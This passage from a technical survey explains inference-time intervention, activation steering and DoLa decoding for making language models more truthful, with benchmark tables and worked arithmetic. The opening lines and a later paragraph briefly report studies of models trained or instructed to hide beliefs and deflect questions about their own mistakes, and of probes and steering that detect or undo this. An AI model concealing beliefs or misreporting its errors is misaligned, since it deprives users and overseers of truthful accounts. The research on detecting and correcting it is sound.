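| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge that read the written reasoning did best on the trained-in lies, scoring 0.82. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did badly when a prompt, instead of training, produced the same secretive behavior, so the kind of lie seems to affect their performance more than how the model acquired it. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 with the prompt, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

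## Inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses probes to try to change a model's answers, whereas a probe alone can only flag false sentences. The probes identify the attention heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones. ITI then shifts those activations toward the "true" side while the model writes.

### How the shift works

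Li and colleagues paired each TruthfulQA question with each of its reference answers, an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false per question, which gave them 5,918 labeled pairs. They ran every pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded each attention head's output at the last token. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total, and each head outputs 128 numbers.

They trained one linear probe per attention head on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many probes did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3%. ITI is meant to narrow the 40-point gap between the probes' accuracy and that of the model's own answers.

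ITI keeps the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes and ignores the others. It then shifts the output $a_h$ of each selected head before the layer adds it to the residual stream:

$$a_h' = a_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,d_h$$

Here $d_h$ is a truthful direction of length 1, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. Multiplying by $\sigma_h$ shifts activations further in heads where they vary more along that direction. The method applies the shift at every token the model generates.

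Suppose a head had only two activations, (0.2, −0.1), and its truthful direction were (0.6, 0.8). The head's position along that direction is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 15$, ITI adds 1.5 times the direction, which is (0.9, 1.2), so the activations become (1.1, 1.1). This raises the position along the direction to 1.54 and leaves the component at right angles to it unchanged. The move is large, because if the head's usual positions follow a bell curve around zero, nearly all of them lie between −0.3 and 0.3.

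The shift adds almost no computation, because it is the same for every question and every token. One can compute a layer's combined shift in advance as $\alpha\sum_h \sigma_h Q_h d_h$, where the matrix $Q_h$ maps a head's output back to the residual stream. Storing the result as a bias, a constant that the layer always adds, turns the intervention into a small change to the model's weights. Li and colleagues released a version of LLaMA2-7B edited in this way.

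### Three candidate directions

One possible direction is the probe's weight vector, along which its estimate of truth rises fastest. Another is the difference of means, which is the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. Li and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels. The method doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true", so they used labels for that step.

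The probe's weights and the difference of means can point in different directions. Suppose true and false answers differ by 1, on average, in each of two activations, but the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. A good classifier should give the noisier activation less weight. If the noise is bell-shaped and uncorrelated, the ideal weights are in the ratio 1 to 4, while the difference of means is (1, 1). Moving along the difference of means carries the average false answer to the average true one. Moving along the probe's weights raises the probe's score but can end up away from where true answers usually lie.

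The table compares the directions on LLaMA-7B, each at its best strength. All scores are percentages. "True × informative" is the combined score for generated answers, and MC1 is the multiple-choice score.

| Direction | α | True | True × informative | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | – | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Random | 20 | 32.3 | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 34.7 | 33.4 | 26.2 |
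| Probe weights | 15 | 36.3 | 34.8 | 27.0 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 45.1 | 42.3 | 28.8 |

The random shift was as large as the best one but did almost nothing, so disturbing the heads is not enough. The difference of means clearly outperformed the probe's weights, and Li and colleagues used it in their other experiments. They suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes a model to write true text.

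Selecting which heads to shift also mattered. Shifting all heads gave a combined score of only 35.4%. Shifting individually selected activations instead of whole heads produced true answers 55.3% of the time, but the combined score was 39.2% because many answers were uninformative.

### Truthfulness against helpfulness

Li and colleagues chose $K$ and $\alpha$ by testing different values on LLaMA-7B, using 5% of the questions to find directions and another 5% to compare results. As $\alpha$ grew, the combined score rose and then fell. A stronger shift produced more true answers, but also more replies of "I have no comment", which count as true but uninformative. They settled on $K = 48$ heads and $\alpha = 15$, and recommend a higher $\alpha$ for users who worry more about false answers than unhelpful ones.

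ITI had its largest reported effect on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. The paper's abstract describes this as a rise in truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%, but these scores combine truthfulness and informativeness. The loss of informativeness is clearer in Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. Dividing the combined score in the table by the share of true answers gives the share of informative answers.

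| Model | True | True × informative | Informative | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 99 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 66.6 | 65.1 | 98 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 93 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 88.6 | 74.0 | 84 | 38.9 |

The shift also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's average loss per token rose from 2.63 to 3.36. Since the loss is $-\log p$, the typical probability Vicuna gave to the correct next token fell by about half ($e^{-0.73} \approx 0.48$). Alpaca's loss rose half as much.

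### Did the model know the truth?

Li and colleagues take the success of the shift as a sign that pretraining teaches a model what is true, even when its output suggests otherwise. But their experiments do not rule out other explanations.

One problem is that Li and colleagues found and tested the directions on the same benchmark. They used different halves of the questions, but true answers in both halves often begin with "No", so a direction that only makes a model more likely to deny a question's premise would raise the model's score.

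The shift may also make the model more cautious. The prompt in these experiments includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and a shifted model may just be following it more often. The model can't abstain on the multiple-choice task, and the gains there were much smaller. Alpaca's share of true answers doubled when it wrote freely, but its multiple-choice score (MC1) rose by only 4 points. MC1 is an imperfect check, but a model that had gained access to the right answers should have improved more.

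The paper prints the individual answers from one run on LLaMA-7B, and they show the same pattern. The share of true answers rose from 31.6% to 54.5%, while the share of informative answers fell from 96.7% to 93.3%. The questions in one category are about people who share a first name with someone more famous. The shift turned 8 of the 23 answers in this category from false to true, but none of the eight gives the right name. For a billionaire and former mayor called Bill (the reference answer is Haslam), the answer changed from "Bill Gates" to "I have no comment". For a venture capitalist called Steve (Jurvetson), it changed from "Steve Jobs" to a sentence saying that Jobs co-founded Apple and ran NeXT, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

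The answers about superstitions fit the hypothesis better. Asked about smashing a mirror, the shifted model answers that the pieces will break, and no longer that you will have seven years of bad luck. It also answers that nothing happens if you walk under a ladder. LLaMA-7B's training data surely contained both the superstition and the plain fact, and here the shift seems to have changed which one the model wrote.

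Some of the other corrections are doubtful. When asked what Salieri did to Mozart, the original model answered that Salieri killed him. The shifted model answered that the two were not contemporaries, which was counted as true in the run, although both composers worked in Vienna in the 1780s. The shift also made some correct answers wrong, such as one that changed from the United Arab Emirates to the United States.

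A more direct test separates questions by whether the model knows the answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models each question six times. They counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right all six times, and as not knowing it if it was wrong all six times. They then looked for questions where a model knew the answer but got it wrong when the prompt changed. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate.

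Simhi and colleagues shifted 48 attention heads, as in ITI, using a separate direction for each kind of error. On TriviaQA, the shift corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions whose answers the models knew, and 5% to 7% of other errors. The difference supports the idea that steering mostly draws on knowledge already in the model, but the shift left most errors on known facts uncorrected.

Errors of that kind are also a minority. Llama-3.1-8B could answer about 15,800 of the TriviaQA questions correctly, but got about 5% of those wrong under realistic prompts. It never answered another 7,400 correctly. If the correction rates held across the whole dataset, the two shifts would fix about 490 of 8,200 errors, or 6%, before counting any correct answers they made wrong.

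### Pushing activations beyond their normal range

The toy head moved 15 standard deviations, far beyond any value it would normally take. A shift this large can change the output through parts of the network that ordinary variation never affects. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether this happens with a different kind of steering, which makes a model abstain.

Che and Li used a published feature of Gemma 2 2B that tends to be more active when a question is about a person, film, city or song the model doesn't know. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Steering with the feature in the published way raised abstention on unfamiliar subjects from 33% to 79%. They then changed the feature only at the last token of the subject's name. When they set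 it to a high but natural value, abstention rose by 1.5 points, which could be chance. A value beyond the natural range raised it by 12 points.

A companion feature marks familiar subjects. Gemma answers questions about a game more accurately when they call it "Battlefield Play4Free" than when they call it "BFP4F", and across 500 such pairs the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. When Che and Li copied all the activations at that point from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. Copying the familiarity feature alone had no effect on accuracy, so the improvement depended on something else in the activations.

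Directions built from a difference of means, as in ITI, gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the natural value along the direction from a question about an unknown subject into one about a known subject reproduced 89% of the usual difference in abstention, but the reverse removed only 7% of it. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. A direction can therefore be enough to trigger a behavior that the model normally produces in other ways. Che and Li did not test ITI itself, but their results weaken any argument that a model was already using a direction because shifting its activations along that direction changes its behavior.

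### Shifts that adapt to the question

ITI applies the same vector whatever the user asks. To check whether a universal vector makes sense, *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) plotted the difference between Llama-2-7b-chat's activations on a correct and an incorrect answer to each TruthfulQA question. Many of the differences pointed roughly the same way, but others did not, and some pointed against the overall trend.

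Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network to predict a correction vector from the activations at the end of each question. They kept only the vector's components along the main directions in which correct and incorrect answers differ, and added the result at one layer. They reported more truthful open-ended answers from several models, and improvements on other hallucination tests. The drawback is that the additional network must be trained, again on TruthfulQA's answers.

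Other successors vary the strength of the intervention. According to Wang and colleagues, LITO generates answers at several strengths and uses a trained network to choose among them. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that intervening with the same strength every time can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and its method intervenes only when it detects a problem.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, make this decision for each token. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $m$ a threshold and $s$ a target, they replace the activations $h$ with

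$$h' = \begin{cases} h + (s - h\cdot v)\,v & \text{if } h\cdot v < m \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5 and a target of 1, a token at 0.2 moves up by 0.8, while a token at 0.7 stays where it is. In tests on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, uniform steering harmed general ability more than the selective methods did, and it made long conversations repetitive.

### Other tasks and newer models

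Li and colleagues tried their TruthfulQA directions, without further tuning, on three other tests. In the first two, LLaMA-7B had to give the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4, so guessing would score 50%. The third, MMLU, is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Test | LLaMA-7B | With ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
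| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

The directions transferred to these tests, but the gains were small and none of the tests required the model to write an answer. Li and colleagues suspect that MMLU improved partly because its format resembles TruthfulQA's.

Results on newer models are less encouraging. *REAL* (2025) proposes an alternative way of choosing where to intervene and tests ITI as a baseline on seven models. The table gives scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice task for four of them.

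| Model | MC1 | MC1 with ITI | MC2 | MC2 with ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 40.5 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 58.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 60.2 | 40.5 |

ITI lowered the performance of both Qwen models toward that of the much older LLaMA-7B. Too strong a shift could cause such a drop, and researchers proposing a rival method have little reason to tune ITI carefully as a baseline. But if ITI needs careful tuning on each model, it is less useful than the original results suggest. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found similarly uneven results, with many models showing no improvement.

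Newer methods can still help newer models. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) calculates the shift using techniques from control engineering. The method raised Llama-3-8B's combined score on TruthfulQA by about 17%, while more than 96% of the answers remained informative.

The benefit can disappear on other factual questions. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tested steering on questions that have no valid answer, where a model should say so instead of inventing one. With the best steering strength for each of 16 models, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 0.13 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for math and 0.09 for code. It fell by only 0.004 for factual questions, on which only 4 of the 16 models improved.

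*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason, based on experiments with Llama-3.3-70B. It separates directions that mark truth in every domain tested from directions that do so in only one, such as logic or facts about fictional worlds. Steering along a domain's own direction made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the general direction slightly reduced this relative confidence, even though probes could use that direction to detect truth in all the domains. A general direction that worked for steering would be the most useful kind, because nobody would have to know in advance what a user will ask.

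Steering a model toward a supplied document can also make it rely on bad documents. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), steering made models more likely to follow a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training, as intended. Accuracy barely changed when there was no passage, but it dropped significantly for every method and model when the passage was irrelevant or misleading, because the models had become more likely to follow any passage they were given.

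The best evidence that steering transfers to new settings comes from work on honesty. Herbster and colleagues told a model about a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect questions about the mistake. Steering restored much of its honesty, and a direction learned from only 50 such scenarios also worked in a social deduction game and on models fine-tuned to hide something. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) spread the shift in activations across many layers. This improved honesty in six of seven models on MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise.

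In all these cases the model already has the correct information, often in the prompt itself, and the shift only has to make the model more likely to output it. Such a shift would not have helped DeepSeek-V3 state Kalai's birthday correctly, because the model did not have the date.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also compared ITI with two simpler methods, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning, which could use the same 5% of TruthfulQA, about 41 questions. Few-shot prompting puts those questions and their true answers in the prompt. Fine-tuning trained all of LLaMA-7B's weights to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely.

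| Method | True | True × informative | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 49.1 | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting with ITI | 53.5 | 51.4 | 32.5 |

Prompting matched ITI on truth and beat it on the other two measures, with almost no uninformative answers. It also needs no access to activations. Adding ITI to the prompt raised the combined score by another 2 points but did not improve MC1. A model can pick up patterns specific to TruthfulQA from the examples in the prompt, just as probes can from their training data, so the advantage of prompting may be equally limited to this test. Fine-tuning did worst, but 41 questions are very few for training billions of weights.

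Larger studies have compared steering in general with other methods. *AxBench* (2025) tests whether a model can follow an instruction while working a given concept into its response. Herbster and colleagues cite it among the studies in which prompting and fine-tuning outperformed steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute part of that result, finding that more carefully chosen and labeled sparse autoencoder features come close to fine-tuning with LoRA adapters on the same benchmark. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) also cites work in which steering changed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, about as effectively as fine-tuning.

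Getting a model to mention a concept or stop flattering users is easier than making it more factually accurate, because neither change requires new knowledge. Tian and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a larger set of preference pairs did better than ITI on factual accuracy.

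## DoLa and decoding by contrasting layers

Inference-time intervention needs labeled true and false answers to find its directions. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for "Decoding by Contrasting Layers", needs no labels and changes only how each token is chosen, not the weights or activations. It compares the model's final prediction with one read from an earlier layer, and favors tokens whose probability rose between the two.

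The idea rests on evidence that early layers mostly handle grammar and word patterns, while later layers add facts. Suppose a model must name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" may be likely from the early layers onward because it fits the sentence, while "Olympia", the right answer, becomes likely only in the later ones. If "Seattle" is still slightly more likely at the final layer, that late rise could reveal the right answer.

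### How DoLa picks a token

A model normally computes logits only after its last layer. But each layer just adds to the residual stream, so the same output step also gives a usable prediction from an earlier layer. If $h^{(j)}$ is the vector after layer $j$ and $\phi$ is the step that turns a vector into logits, the prediction at layer $j$ for token $x$ is

$$q_j(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\phi(h^{(j)})\big)_x$$

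For the final layer $N$, this is the model's ordinary prediction $q_N$. From a set $J$ of early layers, DoLa picks the layer $M$ whose prediction differs most from the final one:

$$M = \arg\max_{j \in J}\ \mathrm{JSD}(q_N, q_j), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac12\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}$$

Here $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$. This measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they put more of their probability on different tokens. DoLa chooses the layer separately for each token it generates.

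It then subtracts the early log probability from the final one and applies a softmax:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \log q_N(x) - \log q_M(x) & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \hat p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(F)_x$$

Chuang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$, so a token remains a candidate only if its final-layer probability is at least a tenth of the top token's. The softmax exponentiates the log ratios, so the candidates' new probabilities are proportional to $q_N/q_M$.

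The table works this out with invented numbers. It includes an absurd third token, "banana", and ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

| Token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | DoLa without cutoff | DoLa with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1% | 11% |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 7% | 89% |
| banana | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 92% | 0% |

Between the two cities, Olympia gets 8/9 of the probability, although Seattle ranked first in the model's final prediction. The cutoff, 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, removes "banana", which would otherwise beat both cities because its tiny probability happened to rise a hundredfold.

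The cutoff also protects easy tokens. When a model gives "the" nearly all the probability from the early layers on, the ratio for "the" is close to 1, and almost any other token could have a higher ratio. But once the top token has more than 10/11 of the final probability, no other token can have even a tenth of that token's probability, so DoLa has to pick the top token.

Chuang and colleagues examined whether LLaMA-7B settles on facts in its later layers. When the model answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing until the last few layers. Its predictions for words like "was", or words copied from the question, settled by the middle layers. On a larger set of sentences with labeled names, layer 0 (the starting word vectors) was the layer whose prediction differed most from the final one for 76% of ordinary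 tokens but only 36% of tokens in names. So the model tends to settle names later than other words, though this alone doesn't show that the late changes make its predictions more accurate.

DoLa's users have to decide which early layers it can choose from. Chuang and colleagues split the layers into two to four blocks, used only the even-numbered layers, and used validation data to pick a block. The last block worked best for TruthfulQA and the first for the other tests. They also added a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, because DoLa tended to repeat itself in long answers.

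### Results on the original LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of the original LLaMA, from early 2023, on TruthfulQA and three other benchmarks. FACTOR uses passages from news or Wikipedia and checks whether the model gives the correct continuation a higher probability than three incorrect ones. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K has school math problems. The table gives scores as percentages, first with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa.

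| Test | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
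| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The gains are large on TruthfulQA and modest elsewhere. On LLaMA-7B, DoLa came close to inference-time intervention, which scored 43.5% for true and informative answers but needed labels. The other baseline was contrastive decoding, an older method that subtracts a separate, smaller model's log probabilities from the larger model's. With LLaMA-7B as the smaller model, it made LLaMA-33B answer "I have no comment" to 63% of the TruthfulQA questions and lowered its GSM8K score from 33.8% to 28.4%. Contrastive decoding beat DoLa in only one of the six FACTOR comparisons, with LLaMA-33B on the Wikipedia passages.

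Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA comes from answering more questions. With ordinary decoding, LLaMA-33B replied "I have no comment" 38% of the time, which the benchmark counts as true but uninformative. DoLa cut this to 8%, and the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Among informative answers, about 53% were true with DoLa, against 46% without. But DoLa gave more false answers overall, so a user who would rather have no answer than a false one would be worse off.

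The repetition penalty may explain part of this shift. The prompt contains the phrase "I have no comment", so a penalty that counts tokens in the prompt would make the model less likely to produce it. Chuang and colleagues studied the penalty's effect on StrategyQA and GSM8K, where it helped DoLa and hurt ordinary decoding, but they did not study its effect on TruthfulQA.

Individual answers from LLaMA-33B show both effects. With DoLa, the model corrected its date for the official signing of the Declaration of Independence from July 4, 1776 to August 2, and it stopped telling people to wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing. But it had declined to comment on the effects of red shoes, and with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide, which the judge marked false.

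The evidence for DoLa's rule for choosing a layer is mixed. The choice matters, since LLaMA-13B's score on FACTOR's news passages fell to 53.8%, well below ordinary decoding, when the layer was chosen at random. But a single fixed layer, picked on validation data, beat DoLa's changing layer in seven of the eight FACTOR comparisons. Chuang and colleagues preferred the changing layer because the best fixed layer varied between datasets and took more runs to find.

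The method also failed on GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, whose score on the news passages dropped from 41.0% to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models store too few facts for their layers to differ usefully.

DoLa needs extra computation because it computes a prediction over the whole vocabulary at every candidate layer. Chuang and colleagues found that decoding took 1% to 8% longer. Later papers reported larger slowdowns. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports a 24% increase on LLaMA-7B, and *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop in speed from 35.8 to 30.8 tokens per second.

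### The missing softmax

The MC2 scores, the most impressive numbers in the table, depend on how answers are scored. In a multiple-choice test, an answer's score is normally the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and an extra token can never raise the total. Chuang and colleagues skipped the final softmax and added up the raw values of $F$ instead. These can be positive, in which case every extra token raises the score. If $F$ were 2 for each token, an answer of three tokens would score 6 and an answer of eight tokens would score 16, regardless of which was true.

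Chuang and colleagues disclosed in an appendix that they left out the softmax because doing so gave better results on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice task. They reported that LLaMA-7B's MC2 score was 63.8% without the softmax and 52.2% with it. They did not discuss answer length.

Da Silva and colleagues found the length bias while testing whether DoLa works on other models. To show how large it was, they took LLaMA-7B without layer contrast, shifted its logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and again skipped the softmax. This raised MC2 from 40.6% to 61.5%, close to the 61.8% that DoLa without the softmax scored in their tests. Rewarding length was therefore enough to produce nearly all of the apparent gain, because the right answer is often the longest one.

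With the softmax restored, DoLa's MC2 score on LLaMA-7B was 52.0%, still 11 points above ordinary decoding, and MC1 rose from 25.7% to 31.8%. But Da Silva and colleagues got these scores only with the cutoff switched off ($\alpha = 0$). At the standard value of 0.1, MC2 was 44.1%, and MC1 was 25.5%, no better than ordinary decoding. Chuang and colleagues' own scores with the softmax almost exactly match Da Silva and colleagues' scores without the cutoff, which suggests that they may also have switched it off for this test.

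The cutoff does more harm in multiple-choice tests than in free generation, where the model never picks a token below it. The answers in a multiple-choice test are fixed, so a single unusual word that falls below the cutoff can give a true answer an extremely low score.

The missing softmax doesn't affect the answers the models generated. A softmax never changes which token ranks first, so greedy decoding gives the same text with or without it. The gains in true and informative answers therefore need a separate check. Da Silva and colleagues did not attempt one because the original GPT-3 judge was no longer available.

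### Little effect on newer models

Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models in all, searching over blocks of layers and cutoff values. The table shows the setting with the best MC1 or FACTOR score for each model, a choice that favors DoLa. Scores are percentages, and FACTOR refers to the news passages.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
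| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA-7B and Pythia, the two oldest models, improved clearly on TruthfulQA, and Pythia got worse on FACTOR. Qwen 2 72B had the highest TruthfulQA scores without DoLa and the largest drop with it. Its MC2 score fell 17 points, partly because the setting was chosen by MC1. Another cutoff gave an MC2 of 60%, but no setting matched ordinary decoding on either measure.

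To find out why, Da Silva and colleagues read predictions from every layer as the models processed TruthfulQA questions. The right and wrong answers both had a very low probability through most of the network and then rose sharply at the same layer. DoLa assumes instead that the wrong answer is already likely in the early layers and the right one catches up later. Suppose that in the earlier example Seattle and Olympia both had a probability of 0.0001 in the early layers. Their ratios would be 5,000 and 4,000, so Seattle would still rank first, with the same 5-to-4 lead as in the model's ordinary prediction.

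Yu and colleagues found the same weakness by measuring the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's predictions on 1,000 trivia questions. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. The final prediction had an average entropy of 1.37, while the early prediction that DoLa used had 11.75. The maximum for the model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$, so the early prediction was almost perfectly flat. On average, the 25 most likely tokens in the early prediction and the 25 most likely in the final one had only 0.43 tokens in common.

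A flat early prediction cancels out of DoLa's formula. If every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ has early probability $1/V$, then

$$F(x) = \log q_N(x) + \log V$$

The constant $\log V$ is the same for every token, so the softmax removes it and returns the model's ordinary prediction. This fits the results for Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, whose best TruthfulQA settings had no cutoff and gave scores almost identical to ordinary decoding. Skipping the softmax could favor longer answers, because the constant would stay in the score and each additional token in Llama 3 would add about 11.8.

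DoLa contrasts the final layer with the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from it. When the final prediction is confident, that earlier layer's prediction is often nearly flat. Yu and colleagues report that DoLa often picked the earliest layer available. Sakai and colleagues found that, with LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, it picked the first layer of its block for more than 80% of tokens.

Nobody has established why the original LLaMA differs. Da Silva and colleagues suspected the second stage of pretraining that many newer models go through, but in OLMo the late, simultaneous rise was already visible early in the first stage. They also compared the models' architectures and found no pattern.

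### Later ways of contrasting layers

Yu and colleagues keep the subtraction but replace the early layer with a damaged copy of the whole model. PruneCD skips a few layers in the middle and lets the remaining ones run to the end, which produces a worse but still meaningful prediction $p_{\text{pruned}}$. The score of a token is then

$$\log p_{\text{full}}(x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{pruned}}(x)$$

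where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast. To find which layers to skip, they removed one layer at a time and kept the ones whose removal lowered the MC1 score on part of TruthfulQA the most. (Testing every set of four layers out of 32 would have taken 35,960 runs.) The pruned model's predictions had an entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model's.

The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again in percent. Activation Decoding and END, two other decoding methods, adjust the final prediction using the entropy of the model's activations and of its predictions across layers.

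| Decoding | True | Informative | MC1 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 88.9 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 67.0 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| DoLa | 79.1 | 66.5 | 38.7 | 67.3 | 37.3 | 73.4 | 78.2 |
| Activation Decoding | 83.7 | 54.3 | 36.3 | 67.4 | 37.4 | 75.7 | 78.5 |
| END | 86.7 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 67.1 | 36.9 | 75.3 | 77.6 |
| PruneCD | 92.8 | 85.2 | 42.8 | 67.5 | 37.6 | 76.6 | 81.4 |

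PruneCD did best in every column. It made the written answers both more truthful and more informative, while DoLa made them more informative but less often true, as it had with LLaMA-33B. PruneCD's largest gains were on TruthfulQA, the benchmark used to choose its layers. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which ask for facts, all five methods scored within one percentage point of each other, so the choice between them hardly matters for ordinary factual questions on this model.

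Sakai and colleagues instead kept DoLa's contrast with an early layer but chose that layer using each layer's attention to the earlier tokens. One of their rules picks the layer whose attention pattern differs most from the final layer's. Two others pick the layer where attention is most concentrated or most spread out. On LLaMA-7B, choosing the layer with the most concentrated attention gave an MC2 of 62.8%, compared with 56.5% for DoLa and 40.4% for ordinary decoding.

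Sakai and colleagues also report gains for DoLa itself on newer models, which conflicts with Da Silva and colleagues' findings. Both groups tested the first version of Mistral 7B. Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa raised MC2 from 48.0% to 56.3%, while Da Silva and colleagues found no change. A difference in scoring is a likely reason. Sakai and colleagues followed Chuang and colleagues' original procedure, and if that included skipping the softmax, their scores would contain the same bonus for length. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four ways of choosing a layer gave an MC2 of 57.4% or 57.5%, which is consistent with the layer making little difference.

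Their FACTOR results are more favorable to DoLa. On the Wikipedia passages, which Da Silva and colleagues did not use, DoLa raised Llama-3.1-8B from 63.9% to 67.4% and Llama-3.2-3B from 56.5% to 61.6%. The gains on the news passages were half a point or less. But Gemma-2-2B fell from 67.7% to 46.5% on news and from 52.4% to 40.4% on Wikipedia. Da Silva and colleagues had noticed that the related Gemma 2 9B is unusual in giving its top token a probability near 1 even in the early layers. An early prediction that is confident but wrong can distort the ratios far more than one that spreads probability evenly.

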